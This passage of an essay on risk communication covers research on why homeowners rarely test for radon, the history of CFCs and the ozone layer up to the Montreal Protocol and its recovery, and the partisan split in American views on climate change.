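Sandman's explanation was that no one is to blame for natural radon. It was "God's radon", he said, whereas in Vernon the state was imposing a risk on people without asking them. The case comes close to a natural experiment, because the same gas provoked different levels of outrage. But the cost of acting also differed. Protesters could stop the dump without spending money on their houses, while a homeowner with radon had to pay for a test and perhaps a repair. Chess's remark about the protesters was also a guess, as nobody had surveyed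 them.

Officials also behaved differently in the two towns. In Clinton, New Jersey, where high levels of natural radon were found in 1986, the state worked closely with residents, and Chess and Hance judged the effort a success. In Vernon, officials were so sure the risk was negligible that they left residents out of the decision. The Clinton case suggests that people will respond to a hazard that is no one's fault if the levels are alarming and somebody helps them.

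### What homeowners believed

In 1986 the Rutgers University psychologist Weinstein and his colleagues surveyed 657 randomly selected New Jersey homeowners in and around the area then thought to have the most radon. Only 6.6 percent had tested or were testing. Weinstein, Klotz and Sandman (1988) reported in *Optimistic biases in public perceptions of the risk from radon* that people who had not tested tended to think they were less at risk than their neighbours. They also interpreted ambiguous clues about their homes in ways that supported this belief.

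Optimistic bias is the tendency to think oneself less at risk than comparable people. It is harder to prove for radon than it looks, because a few houses have very high levels that pull up the average, so most homeowners would be right to say that their own level is below average. A sounder test is to ask people to estimate the chance that their own home has a radon problem and the share of local homes that have one. In a representative group with no bias, the two answers should match on average.

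The researchers also surveyed 141 homeowners who had already tested for radon, and this group judged the probability of health effects fairly accurately. Yet in both groups, fewer than half of those who knew that radon could cause lung cancer admitted that getting ill from it would be serious.

*Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989) reports on 141 people who had found more than 4 picocuries of radon per litre in their homes and asked the state for a second test. Many kept files of newspaper clippings, and they averaged 85 percent on a quiz about radon. But their distress had almost no relation to how much radon they had (the correlation with basement levels was 0.10), and knowing more did not make their decisions fit their risk any better. In interviews, many said they wanted somebody to tell them what to do rather than list the options.

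The respondents' emotions fit Sandman's account of a hazard with no one to blame. On a scale from 1 to 5, their concern averaged 3.6 and their anger 1.8, the lowest of the six feelings in the survey.

### Why warnings did not produce tests

If homeowners don't test for radon because they underestimate their own risk, correcting that belief should lead more of them to test. In *Perceived susceptibility and self-protective behavior*, Weinstein, Sandman and a colleague report an experiment with 647 people in the highest-risk part of New Jersey. Half received a phone call and a personal letter warning them that their homes had a substantial chance of high radon. The others received a call and a letter thanking them for taking part in an earlier survey. Everyone got an order form for a $23 test.

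The warning made people more willing to accept that their homes might have high radon levels, but it did not lead them to order more tests. Overall, 15 percent ordered one. People who felt more at risk were more likely to order a test, so a survey alone would have suggested that raising perceived risk would increase testing. The experiment showed no such effect, although a stronger warning might have had one.

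Weinstein and Sandman offered an explanation in *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process* (1992). Most theories of health behaviour place people on a single scale of how likely they are to act, but their model has seven stages: never having heard of the issue, knowing about it but not having thought about acting, being undecided, having decided not to act, having decided to act, acting, and keeping it up. A fact that moves someone from one stage to the next may do nothing for a person at another stage.

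They tested this idea in Columbus, Ohio, where about seven in ten homes had radon above the EPA's action level. *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* (1998) reports on 1,897 homeowners who had watched a short video of basic facts and were either undecided about testing or had decided to do it. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive nothing more, a video about the high risk in Columbus, a video on how to test and an order form, or both videos and the form. Nine or ten weeks later, the researchers asked who had ordered a test.

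| Stage at the start | Nothing more (%) | Risk video (%) | How-to video and order form (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 5.1 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 18.7 |
| Had decided to test | 8.0 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 35.8 |

The risk video helped undecided people make up their minds. Of those who saw it without the order form and instructions, 42 percent moved at least one stage closer to testing, compared with 19 percent of those who received neither. But few who saw the video ordered a test. For people who had already decided to test, the order form and instructions roughly quadrupled orders, while the risk video made no significant difference.

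The model also predicted how many undecided people would order a test. With both videos, 54.5 percent of undecided people moved forward, and 35.8 percent of people who had already decided to test ordered one. Multiplying the two gives 19.5 percent, close to the 18.7 percent of undecided people who ordered a test. This supports the idea of separate steps, though the researchers acknowledged that a complicated single-scale theory could still fit the results. The sample also made success more likely, since 77 percent were college graduates and the researchers had excluded people who had decided not to test.

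The same experiment was the sounder test of optimistic bias. After hearing that 73 percent of local homes had high radon, people put the chance for their own home at 54 percent on average. The video raised their estimates for their neighbours more than for themselves, widening the gap from 4.7 to 8.7 points.

### From a test to a repair

Testing protects people only if it leads to repairs, such as installing a fan that sucks radon from under the floor. In New York, state officials placed free monitors in about 2,300 randomly chosen homes, so the owners did not have to buy a test. Researchers then sent the owners booklets that either included or left out numerical risks, and that either used a commanding tone or encouraged readers to judge for themselves.

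In *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment*, Johnson and Fisher (1989) reported from early results that no booklet was best at everything. A booklet that encouraged judgment and gave no numbers taught people the most facts, while those with numbers brought people's sense of their risk closer to the measurements. The researchers also calculated that readers came away thinking the risk was about ten times the technical estimate. This conflicts with the view that people simply underestimate radon, but the calculation rested on many assumptions, and an earlier study by Johnson and a colleague had found the opposite.

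In a follow-up of the New York households, direct instructions and a clear threshold for action seemed to encourage repairs (Smith, Desvousges and Payne, 1995, *Do Risk Information Programs Promote Mitigating Behavior?*). This fits what the New Jersey homeowners had asked for.

*Communicating Radon Risks Effectively* (Desvousges, Smith and Rink, 2022), a reprinted study from the 1980s, compared three Maryland towns with high radon. Hagerstown had a media campaign, Frederick had the same campaign plus talks and posters, and Randallstown had neither. Attitudes towards testing improved in both campaign towns, but testing rose detectably only in Frederick, where the increase was 8.2 percentage points larger than in Randallstown. Because each approach was tried in only one town, something else about Frederick could have contributed to the increase. The project's final report, Research Triangle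 Institute's *Communicating radon risk effectively*, called a rise in testing from 5 to 15 percent a marketing success, but perhaps not enough for public health.

The largest campaign took place around Washington, D.C., early in 1988. A television station ran reports on radon, and Safeway supermarkets sold test kits at half price. People bought about 100,000 of them. Doyle and colleagues surveyed 920 of the households that returned kits and estimated how many of the area's roughly 382,000 houses above the action level had been tested and repaired. Owners of about 24,800 of these houses bought a kit, and 13,800 sent it back for analysis. About 2,000 said they had reduced their radon, and 1,100 of them could name a method and a cost. Only 376, under 0.1 percent of the houses that needed repair, tested again to check that it had worked.

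Some of this loss comes from the number of steps. If half the people drop out at each of five steps, only 3 percent finish. Homeowners did respond to danger. Among those with readings above 50 picocuries per litre, 53 percent said they had acted, compared with 12 percent of those with readings between 4 and 20. They may also have needed more help. In a New Jersey programme that offered free testing and official advice, 62 percent of those with readings of only 4 to 8 made repairs.

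A high reading does not always increase worry, either. *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model* reports that people whose homes tested above health guidelines were less likely after the test than before it to think that someone in their household would get sick from radon.

### House sales and building codes

Most American homes remain untested for radon despite decades of campaigns. In a New York State survey from the mid-1990s, 82 percent of people had heard of radon, but only 15 percent of those had tested for it, according to *Radon awareness, testing, and remediation survey among New York State residents* (2000). In a 2024 survey for Ohio State University's cancer centre, 75 percent of US adults said their homes were untested and 55 percent said they were not concerned about radon. Cathy Slavik and colleagues found that radon maps encouraged people in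 high-risk areas to test but could discourage people in low-risk areas from testing, according to ecancer's *Maps can encourage home radon testing in the right settings*.

House sales have produced better results. Doyle and colleagues interviewed 303 recent home buyers in Boulder County, Colorado, which had no large radon campaign or state radon law. Over 40 percent of the homes were tested at the time of sale, often because an estate agent had mentioned radon. Of the tested homes above the action level, 54 percent were repaired, and 87 percent of those were retested. This implies repairs in about a fifth of the homes that needed them, compared with 0.3 percent around Washington, even on the looser standard of being able to name a method and a cost.

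The researchers warned that home buyers and the general public are not strictly comparable. Still, a home sale removes several of the obstacles that made the campaigns fail. Buyers are already looking for faults, sellers want to close the deal, an inspector or agent can arrange the work, and the decision has a deadline. Buyers can treat radon as an ordinary defect and ask for a repair without being frightened of it.

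Doyle and colleagues therefore recommended that the government require home sellers to test for radon and disclose the result. They compared radon to seat belts, which many American drivers did not wear until states made them compulsory. The main drawback is that this would be slow. About 5 percent of homes change hands each year, so it would take 14 years to reach half of them, and tenants would depend on their landlords.

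Building codes protect residents who know nothing about radon by transferring the decision to the builder, who can seal the foundations and lay a vent pipe more cheaply than an owner can add them later. Finland tightened its rules for new houses in 2004. When Hannu Arvela and colleagues measured a national sample of new houses in 2009, the average radon level was a third lower than in houses from 2000 to 2005. In the provinces with the most radon, it was about half as high.

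## CFCs: how a scientific warning reached consumers and regulators

Americans cut back sharply on aerosol sprays to prevent a loss of ozone that nobody had yet observed. Ten years later, most New Jersey homeowners would not test for radon, which might already have been in their basements.

The sprays contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Hammitt explains in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that manufacturers first used CFCs for refrigeration. Unlike earlier coolants such as ammonia, they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and they reacted with almost nothing. By the early 1970s manufacturers were also using them to blow plastic foam and, most of all, to push deodorant and hairspray out of cans.

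### From the spray can to the stratosphere

In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported, from measurements over the Atlantic, that the air held about as much of one CFC as industry had ever made. He thought the gas posed "no conceivable hazard". Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would eventually go.

CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years the winds mix them up into the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres above the ground. Most of the world's ozone is there. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, and it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Above most of the ozone, that light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. The free atom then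 starts a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine is free again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that sinks and washes out in rain. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

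Rowland and Molina published their argument that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer in *Nature* in June 1974. That September they calculated that if industry kept making CFCs at the same rate, the ozone layer would eventually shrink by 7 to 13 percent.

No one could check the forecast by measuring the ozone layer, because ozone over any one place varies by tens of percent with the seasons and the models implied a loss of about 1 percent at most by 1974. Most of the harm was still to come because CFCs accumulate. If a CFC lasts 100 years on average and factories release the same amount every year, then after 20 years the air holds only 18 percent of the amount it will eventually hold (1 − e^(−20/100)). If the releases then stop, the gas already in the air takes about 70 years to fall by half, so waiting for a clear loss of ozone would mean living with it for generations.

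### The press and the industry

The *Nature* paper attracted little attention. Newspapers took up the story in September 1974, after Rowland and Molina spoke at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and the *New York Times* reported similar calculations by two Harvard scientists on its front page. Reporters had some background to draw on. In 1971 Congress had stopped funding a supersonic airliner, partly because of a dispute over whether its exhaust would destroy ozone, and at about the same time scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned a federal agency to ban CFC sprays.

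Producers replied that the theory was unproven. DuPont, the largest, told Congress and then newspaper readers that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. The aerosol industry sponsored a speaking tour by Richard Scorer, a British atmospheric scientist who dismissed the theory. *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, a partisan attack on the doubters, likens their methods to those of people who dispute global warming. But the theory was indeed unproven in 1974, when nobody had detected CFCs breaking up in the stratosphere. The producers also funded some of the research that tested it.

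Scientists soon found evidence for the theory without having to observe ozone loss. In 1975 balloon instruments showed that CFC concentrations fell with height, as expected if ultraviolet light was destroying them. In 1976 the chemist James Anderson detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, as the theory also predicted.

### How far aerosol sales fell

Cass Sunstein wrote in a 2007 article comparing the ozone and climate treaties that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the federal ban. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that demand fell by nearly two-thirds before the ban. The number of cans filled fell much less, by roughly a fifth between 1973 and 1975, according to the industry's own count.

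According to figures the CFC makers later published, world output of the two main CFCs, excluding the communist countries, fell from about 810,000 tonnes in 1974 to about 700,000 in 1977. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs, and about half of American use was in sprays, so American sprays took about a quarter of world output, or 200,000 tonnes. The drop of 110,000 tonnes is just over half the amount used in American sprays. Demand for other uses and in other countries also changed, so the comparison is only approximate.

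The figures are compatible if Americans bought somewhat fewer spray cans while manufacturers removed CFCs from many of the rest. In June 1975 S.C. Johnson, a maker of household sprays such as furniture polish, announced that it would stop using CFCs and advertised the change on its labels. Some of what writers describe as a consumer revolt was therefore companies acting before they lost customers. The recession of 1974 and 1975 probably also reduced sales.

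Governments moved more slowly. Oregon passed the first state ban in 1975, to take effect in 1977. The Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected the environmentalists' petition. A federal task force found "legitimate cause for concern" but waited for the National Academy of Sciences. In September 1976, the Academy's committee supported the theory but suggested delaying regulation by up to two years. Federal agencies announced plans to regulate a month later anyway. Alexander Schmidt, head of the Food and Drug Administration, saw a choice between a negligible benefit and a possible catastrophe. The final rules, issued in March 1978, banned nearly all use of CFCs in spray cans from that autumn, with exceptions for products such as asthma inhalers.

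### Why people could give up spray cans

Someone who stopped using a spray deodorant could buy a stick or a roll-on from the same shelf, often for less money. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper than CFCs but flammable. Shoppers chose a deodorant every few weeks and could give up sprays in one step, whereas dealing with radon took several.

Americans were willing to give up CFC aerosol sprays, the one large use they could easily do without, but they kept buying refrigerators and air-conditioned cars, which used the same gases. Regulators also began with aerosols, so it is hard to tell how much they were following public opinion and how much they were choosing the cheapest cut.

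Low cost cannot be the full explanation, because roll-on deodorant was available in Europe too. Sweden, Norway and Canada restricted CFC sprays, but most European countries did little. In 1980 the European Community agreed to cut aerosol use by 30 percent from its 1976 level and to freeze its capacity to produce CFCs. It already had spare capacity, so production could still rise. Unlike their American counterparts, most European environmental groups and newspapers had not campaigned hard on ozone.

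### The lull after 1978

The ban removed the product that Americans associated with the problem, and press coverage declined. The scientific estimates were also changing. The Academy's committees repeatedly calculated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant:

| Estimate | Eventual loss of ozone (%) |
|---|---|
| Rowland and Molina, 1974 | 7–13 |
| Academy, 1976 | about 7 |
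| Academy, 1979 | about 16.5 |
| Academy, 1982 | 5–9 |
| Academy, 1984 | 2–4 |

The estimates changed because chemists were still measuring how fast reactions in the stratosphere take place. In 1977, for example, they found that one reaction ran much faster than they had assumed, which meant that more chlorine would be free to destroy ozone, and the estimates rose. Later measurements lowered them again. Most of the later estimates fell within the 1976 committee's range of 2 to 20 percent, but someone who read only the headline numbers after 1979 would reasonably have concluded that the danger was shrinking.

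Politicians and companies acted on that impression. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs, but the Reagan administration dropped the proposal. DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes. World production of the two main CFCs had fallen to about 600,000 tonnes by 1982, but it returned to about 800,000 by 1987 as growth in foam, cooling and solvents made up for the decline in aerosol sprays. The reassuring estimates were based on the mistaken assumption that emissions would stay constant.

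In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research on the ozone layer but not to any cuts in CFCs. The United States and its allies, which had already given up most CFC sprays, had wanted a worldwide ban on them, while the Europeans had wanted a cap on production that they could easily meet.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to under 200. (One hundred Dobson units is enough ozone to form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) NASA's satellite had recorded the same losses, but its processing software had flagged such low values as suspect. When the agency's scientists checked them, they found that the area of thinned ozone was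 larger than the United States.

No model had predicted the ozone loss over Antarctica, because the models included only reactions between gases. In most of the stratosphere, those reactions soon lock chlorine into harmless compounds. Over Antarctica in winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form. The harmless compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which spring sunlight splits into atoms that destroy ozone. Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986. Other scientists attributed the loss to the solar cycle or changes in the winds.

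Scientists settled the question of what caused the Antarctic ozone hole by flying aircraft into it from southern Chile in August and September 1987. Their instruments showed ozone falling steeply where chlorine monoxide rose. They announced the result on 30 September, two weeks after 24 countries and the European Community had signed the Montreal Protocol.

### Did the hole produce the treaty?

Under the Protocol, industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Poorer countries had ten more years, and members could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed out.

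Benedick denied that the ozone hole frightened governments into signing the Montreal Protocol. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole, and their models could not reproduce it, so the negotiators agreed to set it aside and base their arguments on the models' global forecasts. Edward Parson reached a similar conclusion in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). He gave more credit to a scientific assessment that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies completed at the start of 1986. Until then, national bodies had issued separate reports with conflicting conclusions, and each side could cite the one that suited it. About 150 scientists from several countries worked on the joint assessment, and Robert Watson of NASA coordinated it.

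The assessment's models also showed a small loss of ozone if CFC emissions stayed constant, but a large one if they kept rising. Emissions that grow 3 percent a year double in about 23 years. Even an official who trusted the lowest estimates of the early 1980s could therefore conclude that the world had to limit CFCs.

Karen Litfin, a political scientist, argued the opposite in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She held that negotiators knew about the ozone hole even if they never mentioned it in a session, and that this made them more willing to act on worst-case scenarios. The timing is consistent with her argument, since the main moves towards a treaty all came after the British paper. The agreed cut also went well beyond what the forecasts for constant emissions seemed to require.

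The United States was asking for international controls before the British paper appeared, so the ozone hole cannot explain why it wanted them. The hole may well explain why delegates accepted a cut of half when many European governments had arrived favouring little more than a freeze. The instruction to leave the hole out of the argument limited what delegates could say, but it is much weaker evidence of what persuaded them or their ministers at home.

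The ozone hole had a clearer effect on later decisions. In March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs were mainly responsible for the hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern middle latitudes, where most people live. By 1990 most Americans considered ozone depletion very serious, and that year governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, a deadline they later moved up to 1996.

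### DuPont changes sides

In September 1986 DuPont told its customers that it now supported an international limit on CFCs. European competitors suspected it had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. DuPont had done more research than its rivals, but it said substitutes were still about five years away and nobody would pay for them without regulation. Parson found little sign of a secret breakthrough and concluded that most of the technical progress came after the Montreal Protocol, when companies knew their customers would have to switch.

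In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, saying the evidence did not justify it. Within three weeks, after the international panel had reported its findings, the company announced it would phase them out. This timing suggests that the science influenced the decision. But CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and a company that depended on them might have interpreted the same report differently.

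Companies found cheap alternatives to CFCs for many uses. Electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or solvents made from citrus peel, or change the process so the boards needed no cleaning. Refrigerator makers moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. However, HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them as well.

### Why this gap closed

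The sociologist Sheldon Ungar, in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), assumes that most people learn little science. He argues that they came to understand something about ozone because it matched images they already had. A shield protects the Earth, dangerous rays come through when it fails, and anyone who has had sunburn can imagine the result. The greenhouse effect offered no such picture of danger, since a greenhouse is a pleasant place where plants grow.

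Ungar's account explains why people noticed ozone, but the word "hole" cannot explain why Americans bought fewer aerosol sprays, because they did so ten years before anyone found a hole. The images of a shield and rays were available in 1974, but Europeans had them too and mostly kept buying sprays. Vivid images can also mislead people. When Ann Bostrom and colleagues interviewed people in Pittsburgh in the early 1990s, many confused the ozone hole with global warming, and some blamed warming on spray cans.

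Sunstein uses costs and benefits to explain why the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol but rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He cites EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin-cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. For Kyoto, he cites estimates of $12 billion in benefits and $325 billion in costs. On these figures, a government that cared only about its own citizens would sign the first treaty and reject the second.

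These ratios depend on contestable choices. The EPA placed a value on deaths that would mostly occur many decades later, and the Kyoto estimate came from an early economic model and counted only American benefits. Sunstein warned against drawing general conclusions from two cases. Consumers in 1975 had not seen such calculations. Giving up sprays was cheap, which helps explain what people did once they were worried, but testing for radon was also cheap and protected the buyer's own family.

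Other writers add reasons why the ozone problem was easier for governments to solve than climate change. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries, whereas the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay wealthy emitters to stop. In Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, Solomon says that the people warming will harm most have not yet been born, and that talking about the science will achieve little without a discussion of ethics.

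Parson's account applies mainly to officials and companies. Few members of the public read the 1986 assessment, but it made the science harder for industry to dispute. Grundmann (2018) doubts that knowledge leads to policy in any simple way. Ozone science developed late and governments acted quickly, while efforts to control warming have failed even though scientists have studied carbon dioxide for many decades. This is a fair objection to the idea that governments act once scientists know enough, but Parson makes the narrower claim that a joint assessment helped officials agree on what to do while much was still uncertain.

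The three explanations are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different people at different times. Ungar's fits the public best, and Parson's fits the negotiators of 1986 and 1987. The low cost of replacing CFCs helped at every stage, and it is the most obvious advantage that climate change lacks.

### Recovery

Steinbrecht (2026) reports in *State of the Climate in 2025* that the main decline in ozone lasted from the 1970s to the mid-1990s and that a slow recovery began in about 2000. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the hole.

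The ozone hole still varies greatly with the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum loss more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, reported that a year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. A powerful polar vortex had kept a large area cold enough for ozone loss, and the hole covered an average of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. Anyone who judged the trend from one or two years would probably get it wrong, as with local temperatures.

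The forecast date of recovery has moved later. In 2002 the international assessment expected the ozone hole to disappear by about 2050. The 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world, if countries kept their policies. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, November 2026) reported that researchers expected the hole to recover in the 2070s. The executive summary of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is available, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The assessment also covers what would happen to ozone if governments tried to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere.

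In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal production.

A legal source of emissions may delay recovery further. The Protocol exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues found both assumptions wrong in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). This use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The researchers estimate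 that, at current rates, these emissions could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

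## Climate change: how political division kept the gap open

In 1990 the gap between scientists and the public on climate change looked likely to close, as it nearly had for ozone, but it has stayed open. The share of Americans who blame human activity for climate change has changed little this century, because Democrats moved closer to the scientists' view while Republicans moved away from it.

### The gap in numbers

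In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Most Americans had not heard of the problem. In *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness*, the geographer Kasperson describes a 1982 poll in which fewer than half of respondents knew anything about the greenhouse effect. After interviewers explained it, 12 percent thought it very serious. In a similar poll in 1986, 24 percent did. When pollsters asked people in 1983, 1984 and 1985 to name environmental problems, climate change did not come up. In Roper's poll around the turn of 1988, it ranked 24th of 28 hazards by the share of people who called it very serious.

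The most direct comparisons between the public and scientists come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In 2009 and 2014 it put the same questions to the public and to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society.

| Question | Scientists (%) | Public (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause, 2009 | 84 | 49 | 35 |
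| Human activity is the main cause, 2014 | 87 | 50 | 37 |
| Very serious problem, scientists 2014, public 2013 | 77 | 33 | 44 |
| Very serious problem, scientists 2014, public 2015 | 77 | 46 | 31 |

The size of the gap on seriousness depends on which public poll is used. Scientific American's *Big Gap between What Scientists Say and Americans Think about Climate Change* used the 2013 figure of 33 percent. Pew Research Center's *Elaborating on the Views of AAAS Scientists, Issue by Issue* (2015) used that year's figure of 46 percent, and gave the earlier range for the public as 47 percent in 2009 to 32 percent in 2010.

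Not all AAAS members are climate experts. The Earth scientists among them were slightly more likely than members overall to blame human activity for climate change. Of the Earth scientists, 89 percent did, as did 93 percent of those with a doctorate and a full-time job. But 77 percent of Earth scientists called the problem very serious, the same share as among all members.

Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report that 48 percent of Americans in a March 2026 Pew survey blamed human activity for climate change, and that the share has stayed between 45 and 53 percent since 2016. These results are only roughly comparable with Pew's 2014 figure, because Pew interviewed people by telephone then and surveys them online now. In addition, 17 percent now say they are not sure, while only about 2 percent gave no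 clear answer in 2014.

Other polls from the spring of 2026 produced higher figures. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that 64 percent attributed warming to pollution from human activities when the alternative was natural changes. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, puts the figure at 59 percent. The polls differ by up to 16 points, twice the range of Pew's results over a decade. Even Gallup's figure is more than 20 points below the figure for AAAS members in 2014.

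Worry has risen more clearly than belief. The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming was 35 percent in 1989, 24 percent in 1997, 25 percent in 2011 and 44 percent in 2026.

Climate change still ranks low when people have to choose between issues. Axios (2021) reported that 38 percent of Americans called it a top priority for the government in January 2021, ranking it 15th of 19 issues. Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, asks people to pick the three most serious issues facing the country. The share picking climate change fell from 26 percent in 2024 to 14.5 percent in 2026. The true fall may be smaller because the pollsters may have changed the list of options. In 2024, 27 percent picked "political conflict", but nobody did in 2026.

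### One average, two publics

In 2001, according to Gallup, 72 percent of Democrats, 59 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans attributed warming to human pollution. In 2026 the figures were 90, 65 and 28 percent. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 20 to 62 points, but the simple average of the three groups was 61 percent in both years.

Some of this divergence may come from people switching parties. If Democrats who doubt the science become Republicans, and Republicans who accept it leave their party, the parties move apart even though nobody has changed their mind about the climate. Polls that interview different people each year cannot distinguish party switching from changes of opinion.

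Republicans still worry about other environmental problems. UPI (2026) reported that in 2026 only 6 percent of them worried a great deal about climate change, but 38 percent worried that much about polluted drinking water. Their views on the cause of warming also differ by age. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports that about four in ten Republicans under 30 blame human activity, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 and over.

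### Organised doubt

Several groups worked to persuade Americans that the science was unsettled. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace part of this work to a few prominent physicists. One of them, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, had run a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that first defended President Reagan's missile-defence plans and later disputed the evidence on global warming. Oreskes and Conway argue that these men were motivated less by money than by a belief that environmental regulation threatened economic freedom.

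Oil companies had a financial motive to play down warming. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the temperature forecasts that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with observed temperatures. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on the test, and on average they predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes found that about four in five of the company's research papers and internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming, compared with 12 percent of its paid opinion pieces in newspapers. ExxonMobil denies misleading the public and accuses its critics of selecting documents to fit their case.

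These studies are good evidence of what the company knew and told people, but they do not measure whether people believed the company. CFC producers had also called the science unproven, but Americans still came to worry about ozone. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the effect of such claims directly in an experiment with about 2,000 Americans, published in 2017. People who read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimate of the agreement by about 20 points. Almost all of that gain disappeared among people who also saw a petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed.

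Newspapers may have spread the doubt without meaning to. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff argued in 2004 that journalists had followed a professional norm of presenting both sides. They examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that it is natural. When Maxwell Boykoff repeated the analysis for later years, he found that the leading American papers had largely abandoned this balance by 2005 and 2006. The parties continued to diverge afterwards, so balanced reporting may have helped to start the division but cannot have sustained it.

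### Party cues

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap give more weight to politics. Few people have time to study climate science, so most rely on politicians and commentators they already trust. In Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, McCright and Dunlap found that liberals and conservatives, and Democrats and Republicans, grew further apart in their beliefs and concern about climate change.

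An early case dates from 1997, when President Clinton campaigned for a climate treaty before the Kyoto conference. Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards Clinton's position and strong Republicans did not.

Republican leaders did not always oppose action. John McCain ran for president in 2008 promising to cap emissions. The next year Democrats passed a bill to do so in the House of Representatives, and opposing it became close to a Republican Party position.

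Over the same period, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell sharply, from 71 percent in April 2008 to 57 percent in October 2009 (Pew Research Center, 2009). Michael Dimock of Pew suggested in Common Dreams' *American Public More Complacent About Climate Change* (2009) that the economy and the health-care debate had crowded the subject out. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in a state, its residents became less likely to say that global warming was happening. It is less obvious why a recession would make people doubt warming than why it would distract them from it.

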